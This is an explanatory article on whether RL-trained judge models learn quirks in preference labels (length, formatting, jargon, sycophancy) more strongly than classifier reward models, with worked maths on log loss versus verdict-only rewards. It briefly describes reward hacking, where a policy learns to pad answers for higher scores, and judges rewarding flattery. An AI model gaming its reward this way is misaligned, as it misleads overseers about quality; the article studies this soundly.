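# Whether judges trained to match preference labels learn to reward the labels' quirks

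## The two kinds of reward model and what "more strongly" means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that grades the answers of another model. Developers of language models need one because a simple program can check a sum but can't check whether advice or an essay is good. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the language model further so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Each recorded choice is a preference label, and language models now supply many of these labels in place of people.

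Labels also contain patterns that do not reflect quality, such as a tendency to favor longer answers. A reward model can learn these label quirks. The standard reward model has long been a classifier, which reads an answer and returns a number. Since 2025, several groups have also built RL-trained judges. These are language models that write out their reasoning, give a verdict, and learn by reinforcement learning (RL) to reach the labelled verdict. Whether these judges learn quirks more strongly than classifiers depends on how each learns from a label and on what "more strongly" means.

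### One pair of answers and its label

Suppose a user asks whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. Answer A is "0.9 is larger." Answer B repeats the question, explains what a decimal point does, shows its working under a bold heading and reaches the same answer after 150 words. A labeller picks B. The two numbers come from a starker example of length bias in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where the longer answer is also wrong.

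The training set stores this choice as four items: the prompt, the two answers and a letter for the preferred one. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes them as (x, y_a, y_b, l). The set doesn't record the reason for the choice, so a labeller who found B easier to follow and one who skimmed both answers and picked B because it was longer produce the same label.

### The classifier reward model

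A classifier reward model starts as an ordinary language model. Developers attach a small linear layer, the scalar head, to the network's internal state at the end of the answer. A prompt and one answer go in, and a single number r comes out. To fit that number to the labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952 in which each contestant has a hidden strength. For the pair above it gives

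P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Say the model begins by scoring A at 1.2 and B at 0.7. B's score minus A's is −0.5, so the model gives the label a probability of about 0.38, and the loss is about 0.97. Training on this pair raises B's score relative to A's. Once B leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss has fallen to about 0.13. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores slightly apart even when the model already ranks the pair as labelled. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

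The loss has no term for why B should score higher. B is clearer and longer than A and has the bold heading, and the model can raise B's score by rewarding any of these features. Which one it learns to reward depends largely on which also fits the other pairs in the training set.

### The RL-trained judge

An RL-trained judge keeps the language model's ability to write. It receives the prompt, usually both answers, and an instruction to compare them, and it produces a rationale followed by a verdict. During training the judge samples several such outputs for the same pair. A short program extracts each verdict and checks it against the label:

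reward = 1 if the verdict matches the label, 0 otherwise

This is a verdict-only reward. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use it as a baseline to improve on and point out that it ignores the quality of the written judgment.

The rewards then drive an update to the judge, most often through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO grades each output against the others sampled for the same pair:

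advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two rationales in a group of eight end in B, six end in A, and the label is B, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every word in the two outputs that chose B gets an advantage of +1.73, and every word in the six that chose A gets −0.58. The update makes the words of the first two more likely and the words of the other six less likely. One of the two might give B's explanation as the reason for choosing it and the other might give B's length, but both get +1.73. A rationale that gives B's padding as the reason for choosing A gets −0.58.

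If all eight verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean and the pair contributes no training signal. This differs from the Bradley-Terry loss and affects how each objective treats a weak quirk. GRPO also clips its updates so that no single step moves the judge far, and many versions add a KL penalty for diverging from the pre-RL model. That penalty would tend to preserve the starting model's leanings.

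Four systems from 2025 show the range of designs. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) train judges that name a winner. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose judge is called DeepSeek-GRM, train judges that score both answers. All four use GRPO.

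| Judge | What it writes | Reward | Training before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, by Chen and colleagues | Grading criteria or its own solution, then a verdict | +1 for the labelled verdict, −1 otherwise | Versions built on instruction-following models first imitate a stronger model's reasoning |
| J1, by Whitehouse and colleagues | Reasoning, then a verdict (main version) | 1 for the labelled verdict, plus a reward for being right in both answer orders | None |
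| JudgeLRM, by Chen and colleagues | Reasoning, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer | 2 for the right ranking, −1.5 for the wrong one, with smaller terms for format, closeness to the labelled scores and confidence | None |
| DeepSeek-GRM, by Liu and colleagues | Principles, a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer | +1 if the best answer scores highest, −1 otherwise | Fine-tuning on sampled judgments that agreed with the labels |

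Using +1/−1 rewards instead of 1/0 doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, but the extra terms in J1 and JudgeLRM do. JudgeLRM, for instance, adds a small bonus when the judge ranks the answers correctly and scores them at least as far apart as the labels do.

Judges also differ in how many answers they read at once. A pairwise judge reads both answers and picks one, so its choice can depend on which answer comes first (position bias). A pointwise judge reads and scores a single answer, which rules out position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues built both kinds. Their pointwise judge is trained on labelled pairs, but it scores A and B in separate runs and is rewarded when the two scores match the labelled order. Classifiers work the same way. The term "pointwise" can mislead, because it has a second use. Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-GRM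 pointwise because each answer gets its own score, but the model reads all the answers in one prompt, and they shuffle the answers to avoid order effects.

Papers also use "generative" loosely, for any reward model that produces text, including some trained without RL. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised learning to train a language model to read both answers and output the single letter A or B. The paper shows that with two possible letters, the training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the model's internal scores for the letters, plus a correction term if the labels are softened. So a model can read both answers and reply in text while still learning much as a classifier does. A typical RL-trained judge writes reasoning, usually sees both answers, learns from sampled verdicts and may have imitated a stronger model beforehand. If it turns out more biased than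 a classifier, any of these differences could be the cause.

### Two trainings that both use reinforcement learning

RL can be used both to train the judge and to train another model on the judge's rewards, so the word "policy" can be confusing. It normally means the model that RL is training. Chen and colleagues describe treating the RM-R1 judge "as if it is a policy model", which is accurate, but the judge will eventually supply rewards for a different policy.

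Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) carry out both trainings in sequence in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They use a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge, whose scores count as the truth within the experiment. It scores answers from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learn to reproduce those scores. The reasoning judges learn to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then go through GRPO, with a reward that shrinks as the squared error of their score grows. The judges are then kept fixed while GRPO trains other language models, the policies, on the judges' scores for their answers to about 117,000 prompts that the judges never trained on. Finally, the gold judge grades the trained policies on held-out prompts.

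Both stages sample eight outputs per prompt and run the same algorithm, but the first rewards judgments using a label, while the second rewards answers using only the judge. The padded answer about 0.9 belongs to the first stage, where training on its label can make a judge favour padding. A policy in the second stage never sees that answer, but it will learn to pad if padded answers to its own prompts score higher. Raising the score this way without becoming better is called reward hacking. The second stage can also use a classifier as its reward model, so the policy can be trained with RL even if the reward model was not.

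From here on, "policy" means the model that trains on a reward model's scores.

### When a regularity is a quirk

Some readers want detail. Lambert gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence on regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other lists things to try tonight and daily habits, with a reason for each habit, and suggests seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Someone who has slept badly for months could sensibly prefer the long answer, and a judge that scored it higher would have learned a real preference.

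Zhou and colleagues formally separate an answer's task-related quality from its task-irrelevant attributes, such as tone, wordiness or formatting. They call a judge biased when its verdicts shift systematically with those attributes, or with the surrounding context, while quality stays fixed. They distinguish this bias from plain error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it missed the mistake lacks knowledge or reasoning, and it can make that error without being influenced by any surface feature.

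The definition depends on separating quality from everything else. This is easy for position, since nobody thinks an answer improves by being shown first, but hard for length. A widely used judging prompt, which Lambert reprints, lists "level of detail" as a criterion but also includes an instruction not to let length influence the judgment. The JudgeLRM prompt does much the same. Detail takes words, so the two rise together in ordinary data, and counting how often longer answers win cannot distinguish a quirk from a preference for detail. A better test is to add words to an answer without adding anything the reader could use, and see whether the verdict changes. Answer B is close to such an edit of answer A, which is why its label looks like a quirk and a label for the long sleep answer might not.

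If the gold judge favors bullet points, then bullet points count as quality by definition, and a smaller judge that copies that preference will look accurate.

### Four ways to be more biased

A claim of stronger bias also needs a baseline. Suppose that among pairs of equal quality, the labels favour the longer answer 60% of the time. A judge that favours it 60% of the time reproduces the quirk, and one that favours it 75% of the time exaggerates it. But if the second judge favoured the longer answer 80% of the time before it was trained on the labels, training reduced its bias, even though it is still more biased than the labels. Comparing the trained judge only with a trained classifier would not show this reduction.

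The most direct measure is how strongly the judge prefers the feature. For a classifier, this is the change in score when padding is added. If padding adds 0.4, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the padded version a 60% chance of beating the unpadded one. For a judge that writes verdicts, an experimenter can sample many verdicts on the same pair and count how often the padded version wins. Both kinds of judge can then be compared by the padded version's chance of winning.

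The flip rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when an irrelevant feature is added. Counting only verdicts that were correct at first excludes the judge's ordinary mistakes.

Researchers can also check the reasons a judge gives. A judge may choose the right answer but cite its bullet points as the reason, a failure that Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also treats a right verdict reached for wrong reasons as a failure, and proposes a related measure, rationale consistency, which compares a judge's reasoning with human judgment. A classifier gives no reasons, so researchers can use this measure to rank RL-trained judges but not to compare them with classifiers.

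The last measure is what a policy learns to exploit. It takes the most compute, because it requires the whole second training run, but it is also the closest to the harm people worry about.

These measures can disagree. If the classifier that adds 0.4 for padding is tested on pairs whose true quality differs by a full point, padding the worse answer never overturns a verdict, so the flip rate is zero. But a policy choosing among its own drafts, all about equally good, still gains 0.4 whenever it pads. Conversely, a judge may flip readily for a feature, such as an invented citation, that the policy never produces. A judge's stated reasons can also mislead, since it can write about accuracy while its verdicts follow length, or mention length but choose on the merits. Agreement with the labels doesn't show whether a judge rewards quirks, because a judge can match a quirky label by sharing the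 quirk.

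## What quirks the labels contain, and how far classifiers exaggerate them

Researchers found quirks in labelled text well before reward models were common. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the hypothesis. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time, but the classifier correctly labelled about 67% of one standard dataset and 53% of another. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses often used words like "not" or "never" in contradictions, and the classifier had learned habits like this.

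A preference labeller usually chooses between answers that models wrote. A quirk can enter the labels through the labeller's choice or through the way someone assembled the pairs.

### Length and formatting in human labels

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators and measured the style of the preferred and rejected answers. For general prompts, preferred answers averaged 1,803 characters and rejected ones 1,659, a gap of 8.7%. This is only about a ninth of a standard deviation, because answer lengths vary widely. The gap was 19.4% for code and 3.6% for non-English prompts. Preferred answers to general prompts also had 52% more bold markers, 14% more list items and nearly three times as many headings, though headings were rare, with about one per eight preferred answers and one per 24 rejected ones.

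Other datasets also lean modestly toward longer answers. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always preferring the longer answer would reproduce 57.1% of the human labels from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. The figure for PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from people in many countries, is 57.7%, and random guessing would reproduce 50% in either dataset.

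PRISM also allows a tighter comparison, since each participant rated up to four answers to the same prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings, which were on a scale from 1 to 100. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other answers to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher on average. Scores were 1.93 points higher for the same increase in lists and headings, and 2.14 points lower for the same increase in refusals or disclaimers. These effects are small compared with the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst answers to a prompt.

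Some of the length effect looks like a real preference. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. But the ratings can't show how much of the remaining effect comes from useful detail and how much from padding.

### Agreement, confidence and the state of the rater

Agreement with the user is harder to count as a quirk, because agreeing is not a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. It then calculated the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more than its rival, minus the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, an early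 crowdworker dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries.

Much of this agreement was deserved. When users made correct factual claims, labels in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by more than 14 points. But Chatbot Arena voters also favoured agreement by 23.4 points when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. On the same kind of claim, the margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference for flattery differs between datasets. Even when labels favour agreement because most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can learn to reward agreement itself.

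The evidence on confident tone in human labels is more limited. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, but this doesn't show how often a confident answer wins a comparison because of its tone.

A different kind of bias might come from the conditions of the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress during annotation changes what people reward. Someone who moves from screening distressing material to ranking answers might, for example, start to prefer immediate reassurance. If r(x, y | s) is the score that a rater in state s would give answer y to prompt x, the labels reflect the average of

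σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

over the states that occur in the workforce. Passing moods cancel out as labels accumulate, but a lasting shift in one direction does not. Checking whether raters agree with one another wouldn't catch it either, because raters under the same strain might all shift together. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and nobody has measured the effect in preference data.

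### Five features, exaggerated on purpose

Testing whether a classifier favors a feature more than people do requires having both judge the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

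The study built 100 pairs of answers for each feature. To make each pair, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o answered a question and then rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, for instance by making the answer longer while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. The study compared these two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, so that any unintended changes from rewriting would appear in both.

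Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, where the questions needed expert knowledge, the three were authors of the paper. Four classifier reward models and three prompted judges also judged the same pairs. The classifiers had all been trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. The study reports skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority.

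| Feature | Classifiers preferred the exaggerated version | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often as the classifiers |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% |

On average, the classifiers preferred the exaggerated version in just over 60% of cases. Their miscalibration, the rate at which they disagreed with the human majority, was 39.4%, which is poor given that a coin toss would disagree half the time. For jargon and vagueness it exceeded 50%, which is worse than chance. The human majorities were also weak. For length, the paper's agreement rate of 71.9% implies that all three people made the same choice on only about one pair in six.

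The prompted judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, far more often than people did, while the classifiers preferred it slightly less often than people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the classifiers' training data. When only one answer in a pair had list-style structure, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature between two answers with the choice between them. On the rewritten pairs, the mean correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the classifiers' choices, so people mildly avoided the exaggerated features while the classifiers on the whole rewarded them.

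### Why the gap may or may not be amplification

Bharadwaj and colleagues take this gap as a sign that training turns subtle patterns in the labels into strong preferences. For example, the labels lean only slightly towards jargon, and people shown the same pairs reject it, yet the classifiers choose it nearly half the time.

But which quirks the classifiers exaggerate depends on the baseline. Compared with people judging the same pairs, they exaggerate the preference for jargon but not the preference for structure. Compared with their own training labels, they exaggerate the preference for structure, which rises from 65.5% to 89.5%, but not the preference for jargon, which falls from 54.4% to 47.5%. Both comparisons are imperfect because answers in the training pairs differ in many ways at once, while the rewritten answers differ mainly in one.

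Counting only which answer a classifier picks can also make a small preference look large. Suppose a classifier learned the labels' 54.4% preference for jargon exactly. It would add about 0.18 to the score of an answer with jargon, since σ(0.18) is about 0.54. If the answers in each pair were otherwise equal, the classifier would pick the one with jargon every time. Skew would be 100%, even though the classifier's probabilities matched the labels.

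Several other things could produce the gap:

- **The link between a feature and quality may break.** A classifier may have learned to treat length as a sign of detail, and the rewrites add only length. People notice this and the classifier may not, but it has failed to generalise, which is a different problem from strengthening a lean in the labels.
- **Different labellers may have different tastes.** Bharadwaj and colleagues call the Skywork labels human, but Wang and colleagues, in their survey of preference datasets, list Skywork as partly labelled by models. The classifiers may be reproducing a model's taste accurately.
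- **The rewrites may change more than one feature.** In the paper's printed example of vagueness, the vague answer breaks into headed points while the specific one is running prose. A classifier that favours structure could choose the vague answer for its layout.
- **The lean may predate the labels.** The study has no measurement of the classifiers' preferences before reward training.

Training the same model on different labels tests their influence more directly. Wang and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fitting one classifier to their English labels and another to their labels in other languages. Preferred answers were longer than rejected ones by 8.7 to 19.4% in the English labels, depending on the subject, and by 3.6% in the others. Both classifiers then compared right and wrong answers from a benchmark that supplies each answer in a concise and a verbose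 version. With both answers concise, each classifier picked the right one about 85% of the time. When only the wrong answer was verbose, this fell to 59.8% for the English classifier and 78.3% for the other.

The classifier whose labels had the larger length gap was influenced much more by length. But although the labels in other languages had larger gaps in headings and bold text, the classifier trained on them was influenced less by formatting. The two sets of labels also came from different vendors and covered different prompts, so the length result doesn't prove that the length gap was the cause.

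### When models write the answers and the labels

Many preference datasets now involve no human choice. One cheap method has a large and a small model from the same family answer every prompt, then records the larger model's answer as preferred. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically why this gives a learner an easy shortcut.

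Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bold text, with probability p, and the smaller one uses it with a lower probability q. Someone who sees only the bold text can guess the label by picking the answer that has it, and by tossing a coin when both or neither do. If the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

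If the larger model uses bold in 80% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, the guesser recovers 75% of the labels without judging quality. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because they all come from the same two models. If the larger model uses more bold in maths and less in code, the overall difference may be zero even though bold still predicts the label within each subject.

Real pairs of models can differ this sharply. The larger of two Google Gemma 2 models gave the longer answer 87% of the time. The larger of two OLMo 2 models did so only 48% of the time, so the researchers looked for other cues. They trained a simple classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers to grade-school maths problems using formatting alone, with length left out. It would rank a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared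 with 50% for guessing.

These results show that the shortcut exists. Curci and colleagues tested whether a learner uses it by training policies with direct preference optimization, which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. Policies trained on labels from a single pair of models fit their labels far better than policies trained on labels from a varied pool, but improved less on benchmarks. This is consistent with the policies learning the style cues, though the experiment doesn't show what a classifier reward model would do with the same data.

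An AI labeller choosing between answers from many models avoids part of this problem. In the pool that Curci and colleagues used for comparison, such a labeller preferred the longer answer only 55% of the time. But AI labellers have biases of their own. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled the widely used datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar, tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. The sycophantic choices of the prompted judges in the five-feature study are another example.

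The instructions given to an AI judge can also affect what a model learns from its grades. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading criteria that either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small Llama model on the resulting grades. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked the values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Emphasising randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

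A classifier fitted to AI labels could therefore be more sycophantic than people without exaggerating anything in its training data.

### Quirks in the test data

The preference labels in reward-model benchmarks can have quirks of their own. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that searches for them. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs, such as a test for more than 300 words. The system runs each program on the dataset and keeps the patterns whose association with the label is statistically significant and recurs in data held back from the search.

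The researchers applied the system to RewardBench 2, a benchmark that scores reward models by how often they prefer the right answer. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, the odds that an answer was rejected were 6.4 times higher if it ran past 300 words and 6.1 times higher if it had more than three bullet points. In the safety part, the odds that an answer was preferred were about 25 times higher if it used apologetic language. In the factuality part, answers with section headings were more likely to be preferred. The system found no significant pattern in the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions.

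Some of these patterns are reasonable, since a good answer to a dangerous request often includes a refusal, but they make the benchmark score hard to interpret. For example, a reward model that penalised every long answer would gain points on the first of those tests, and its length bias would look like good judgment.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns. Their experiments on inference data show why that test is needed, since a model may not use a pattern that correlates with the labels. They edited a pattern out of a text while keeping its meaning, then checked whether a trained classifier's prediction changed. Three patterns affected the language model BERT but not its successor, RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same data. Another pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold but had no reliable effect on either model, though only 27 edited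 examples were available for that test.

### Recent classifiers as a baseline

A fair comparison with RL-trained judges needs up-to-date classifiers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five classifiers. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small network.

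One test of length bias used correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems, with the correct ones padded from about 170 words to nearly 480. A classifier without length bias would prefer the correct solution equally often in both forms. The DeBERTa model preferred it more often when it was padded, while several newer classifiers preferred it less often, sometimes enough to choose a concise wrong answer instead. The newer classifiers' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and appear to have overcorrected. An RL-trained judge that favours long answers would therefore look more biased than these classifiers on a measure of preference for length, but not necessarily on a measure that counts bias in either direction.

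The audit also shows that a correlation can mislead about how length affects scores. Across RewardBench 2, the Skywork classifier built on Llama gives somewhat higher scores to longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.27. But it is among the classifiers that penalise length on the maths problems, where the researchers changed the length and kept the answer correct. The correlation also reflects other differences between long and short answers.

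Confidence had a more consistent effect. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five classifiers also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge, although a user would need the reverse.

The classifiers sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time when the user's question included a wrong suggestion, even though they answered the same questions correctly without it. They also showed weak preferences for the writing styles of particular language models. The correlation between style and score averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.4 for some language models.

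Most of these tests use questions with a checkable answer, which makes errors easy to identify but leaves out essays and advice. Fein and colleagues also didn't compare the classifiers with their training labels, so the audit measures how biased current classifiers are but not how much of that bias came from the labels. The labels don't seem to be the only source. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but started from different language models, and they sided with the user's wrong suggestion 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. A difference of that size between a classifier and an RL-trained judge could come entirely from their starting models.

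## What the two training objectives predict

A classifier and an RL-trained judge could learn different preferences even if they start from the same language model and train on the same labels, because their objectives differ.

Suppose a dataset contains pairs of equally good answers, one longer than the other. Each pair has one label, and a share p = 0.6 of the labels favour the longer answer. Nothing else about a pair predicts its label. Let q be the probability that the model picks the longer answer. For a classifier, q = σ(m), where the margin m is the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's. An RL-trained judge may have no such score, but q can be measured as the share of its sampled verdicts that favour the longer answer, and the logit of q, log(q / (1 − q)), serves as its margin.

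The results of this hypothetical example follow by calculus from the loss and the reward, so they are predictions about an idealised model, not experimental findings.

### Matching and maximizing

Statisticians call a loss like Bradley-Terry's a log loss. Its average over these pairs is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and training pushes the margin at a rate of

p − q

Each label for the longer answer pushes the margin up by 1 − q, and each label for the shorter answer pushes it down by q. At q = 0.5 these pushes are the same size, so the margin rises because more labels favour the longer answer. As q rises, each upward push weakens and each downward push strengthens. The totals balance when the classifier's q reaches 0.6, the share of labels that favour the longer answer. The margin is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405.

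With a verdict-only reward of 1 or 0, the judge's expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and the push on the margin is

(2p − 1) q(1 − q)

This is positive for every q between 0 and 1 as long as p is above 0.5. A label for the longer answer raises the margin by q(1 − q), and a label for the shorter answer lowers it by the same amount. If 60% of labels favor the longer answer, the margin therefore rises on average, however biased the judge already is. A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time gets an expected reward of 0.52, while one that always picks it gets 0.60.

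| Chance of picking the longer answer (q) | Push from log loss | Push from verdict-only reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.050 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | +0.048 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | −0.15 | +0.038 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | −0.30 | +0.018 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | −0.39 | +0.002 | 0.598 |

Psychologists call it "probability matching" when people guess each option as often as it turns out to be right, and "maximizing" when they always guess the more likely one. In this example, log loss leads to matching and verdict-only reward leads to maximizing.

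GRPO changes the size of the judge's updates but not their average direction. If a label switches from the longer answer to the shorter one, every reward of 1 in the group becomes 0 and every 0 becomes 1. This reverses the sign of each advantage but not its size, so on average the updates still push the judge toward the more common label.

Writing the verdict as text makes no difference by itself. GRAM learns to output the letter A or B through supervised training with log loss, so it should match the labels as a classifier does.

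### How far a KL penalty holds the judge back

A KL penalty limits how far the judge can move towards maximizing. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the usual objective for training a policy: expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. If a judge trains on the same objective and starts with a chance q₀ of picking the longer answer, the best it can do is

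logit(q) = logit(q₀) + (2p − 1) / β

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, training adds 2 to the logit. A judge that starts neutral, at q₀ = 0.5, ends at 0.88, which is more extreme than the labels' 0.6 but short of certainty. With a penalty five times as strong (β = 0.5), it would end at 0.60, close to the labels, but the same β would not produce this match from a different starting probability.

The result depends heavily on the judge's starting point. With β = 0.1, a judge that picked the longer answer 80% of the time before training ends at 97%. One that started at 10% ends at 45%, so it still slightly favours the shorter answer even though the labels favour the longer one. GRPO divides rewards by their spread and estimates the penalty from samples, so a real run would end at somewhat different percentages.

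This can matter even when the labels' lean is below 60%. In Chatbot Arena's human labels, the lean is an estimated 57.1%. For a neutral judge that could see only length, the formula turns that lean into an 81% preference at β = 0.1, while log loss would leave it at 57.1%.

### Rewards and losses that change the prediction

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce maximizing. Suppose the judge states a probability s that the label favours the longer answer, and earns

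1 − (s − y)²

where y is 1 if the label does favour it and 0 if not. This is a version of the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. The expected reward has a slope of 2(p − s), so it peaks at s = 0.6. A judge that states 60% earns 0.76 on average, and one that states 100% earns 0.60. Rewarding well-calibrated probabilities therefore restores matching, even with RL.

Some existing judges train on rewards closer to this one, such as the squared-error reward that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used for their reasoning judges. When the true score is uncertain, that reward favours predicting the average of the possible scores, so the argument for maximizing doesn't apply to those judges. The argument applies most directly to RM-R1, whose reward depends on the verdict alone.

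Supervised learning doesn't guarantee matching either. Some classifiers use a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), where the margin is measured in favour of the labelled winner. In the example, the average loss falls from 0.92 when the margin for the longer answer is 0.405 to 0.80 when it is 1, and then rises. The loss is lowest at a margin of 1 whether 51% or 95% of the labels favour the longer answer. The margin therefore shows which answer the labels favour but not how strongly, and the Bradley-Terry formula would convert it to a probability of 73% in both cases.

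### Cases where both objectives give the same verdict

As in the earlier jargon example, a classifier that has learned a slight preference exactly will still pick the favoured answer every time. With a margin of 0.405, it always chooses the longer answer, as a judge that maximizes would. The two objectives predict a difference only in how strongly each model favours length.

The same holds when the answers differ in quality. Suppose the shorter answer is better by g, on the scale of the margin, and the labels favour the longer answer with probability σ(0.405 − g). An ideal classifier learns that probability, while an ideal judge trained with a verdict-only reward and no KL penalty always picks the answer the labels are more likely to favour.

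| How much better the shorter answer is (g) | Labels and classifier: chance for the longer answer | Judge: chance for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 0% |

Both judges switch to the shorter answer once it is better by more than 0.405. If only their verdicts are recorded, they have the same flip rate, because padding the worse answer overturns the same verdicts. Maximizing strengthens the preference for length only when the answers are close in quality. When the quality gap is large, the maximizing judge is less biased by one measure, since the classifier still gives the longer answer a 36% chance.

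Whether the difference affects a policy also depends on how the policy is trained. Suppose a policy trains with GRPO and all its drafts for a prompt are equally good, but half are long. A classifier that adds 0.405 for length and a judge that gives the long drafts 1 and the short ones 0 produce identical advantages, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. The size of the length bonus matters when the drafts also differ in quality, because a small bonus then has less influence on the ranking.

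### Why real training may not reach these endpoints

The gradient from a verdict-only reward shrinks as q approaches 1. With plain gradient updates at a fixed learning rate, moving from 0.6 to 0.9 takes about seven times as much training as moving from 0.5 to 0.6. A judge whose training stops early could therefore lean about as much as the labels do, or less.

A judge that starts with a strong preference against the quirk is also less likely to learn it. If the judge picks the longer answer only 5% of the time, the push towards length is about 0.01, compared with 0.55 under log loss. With eight samples per group, about two-thirds of groups will contain no verdict for the longer answer. These groups give no training signal even when the label favours the longer answer, whereas a classifier would learn most from the pairs it gets most wrong.

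What the judge learns also depends on which rationales it already tends to write. Suppose the label is B, and the judge chooses B citing its length in 30% of its outputs and its clarity in 10%. Both rationales earn the same reward, but the length rationale appears three times as often. The simplest form of policy-gradient training adjusts a separate score for each possible output, so it raises the score of the length rationale three times as much. If the judge had started out citing clarity more often, training would strengthen that habit instead. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to study this kind of self-reinforcing process, focusing on how the starting model affects what it learns from RL.

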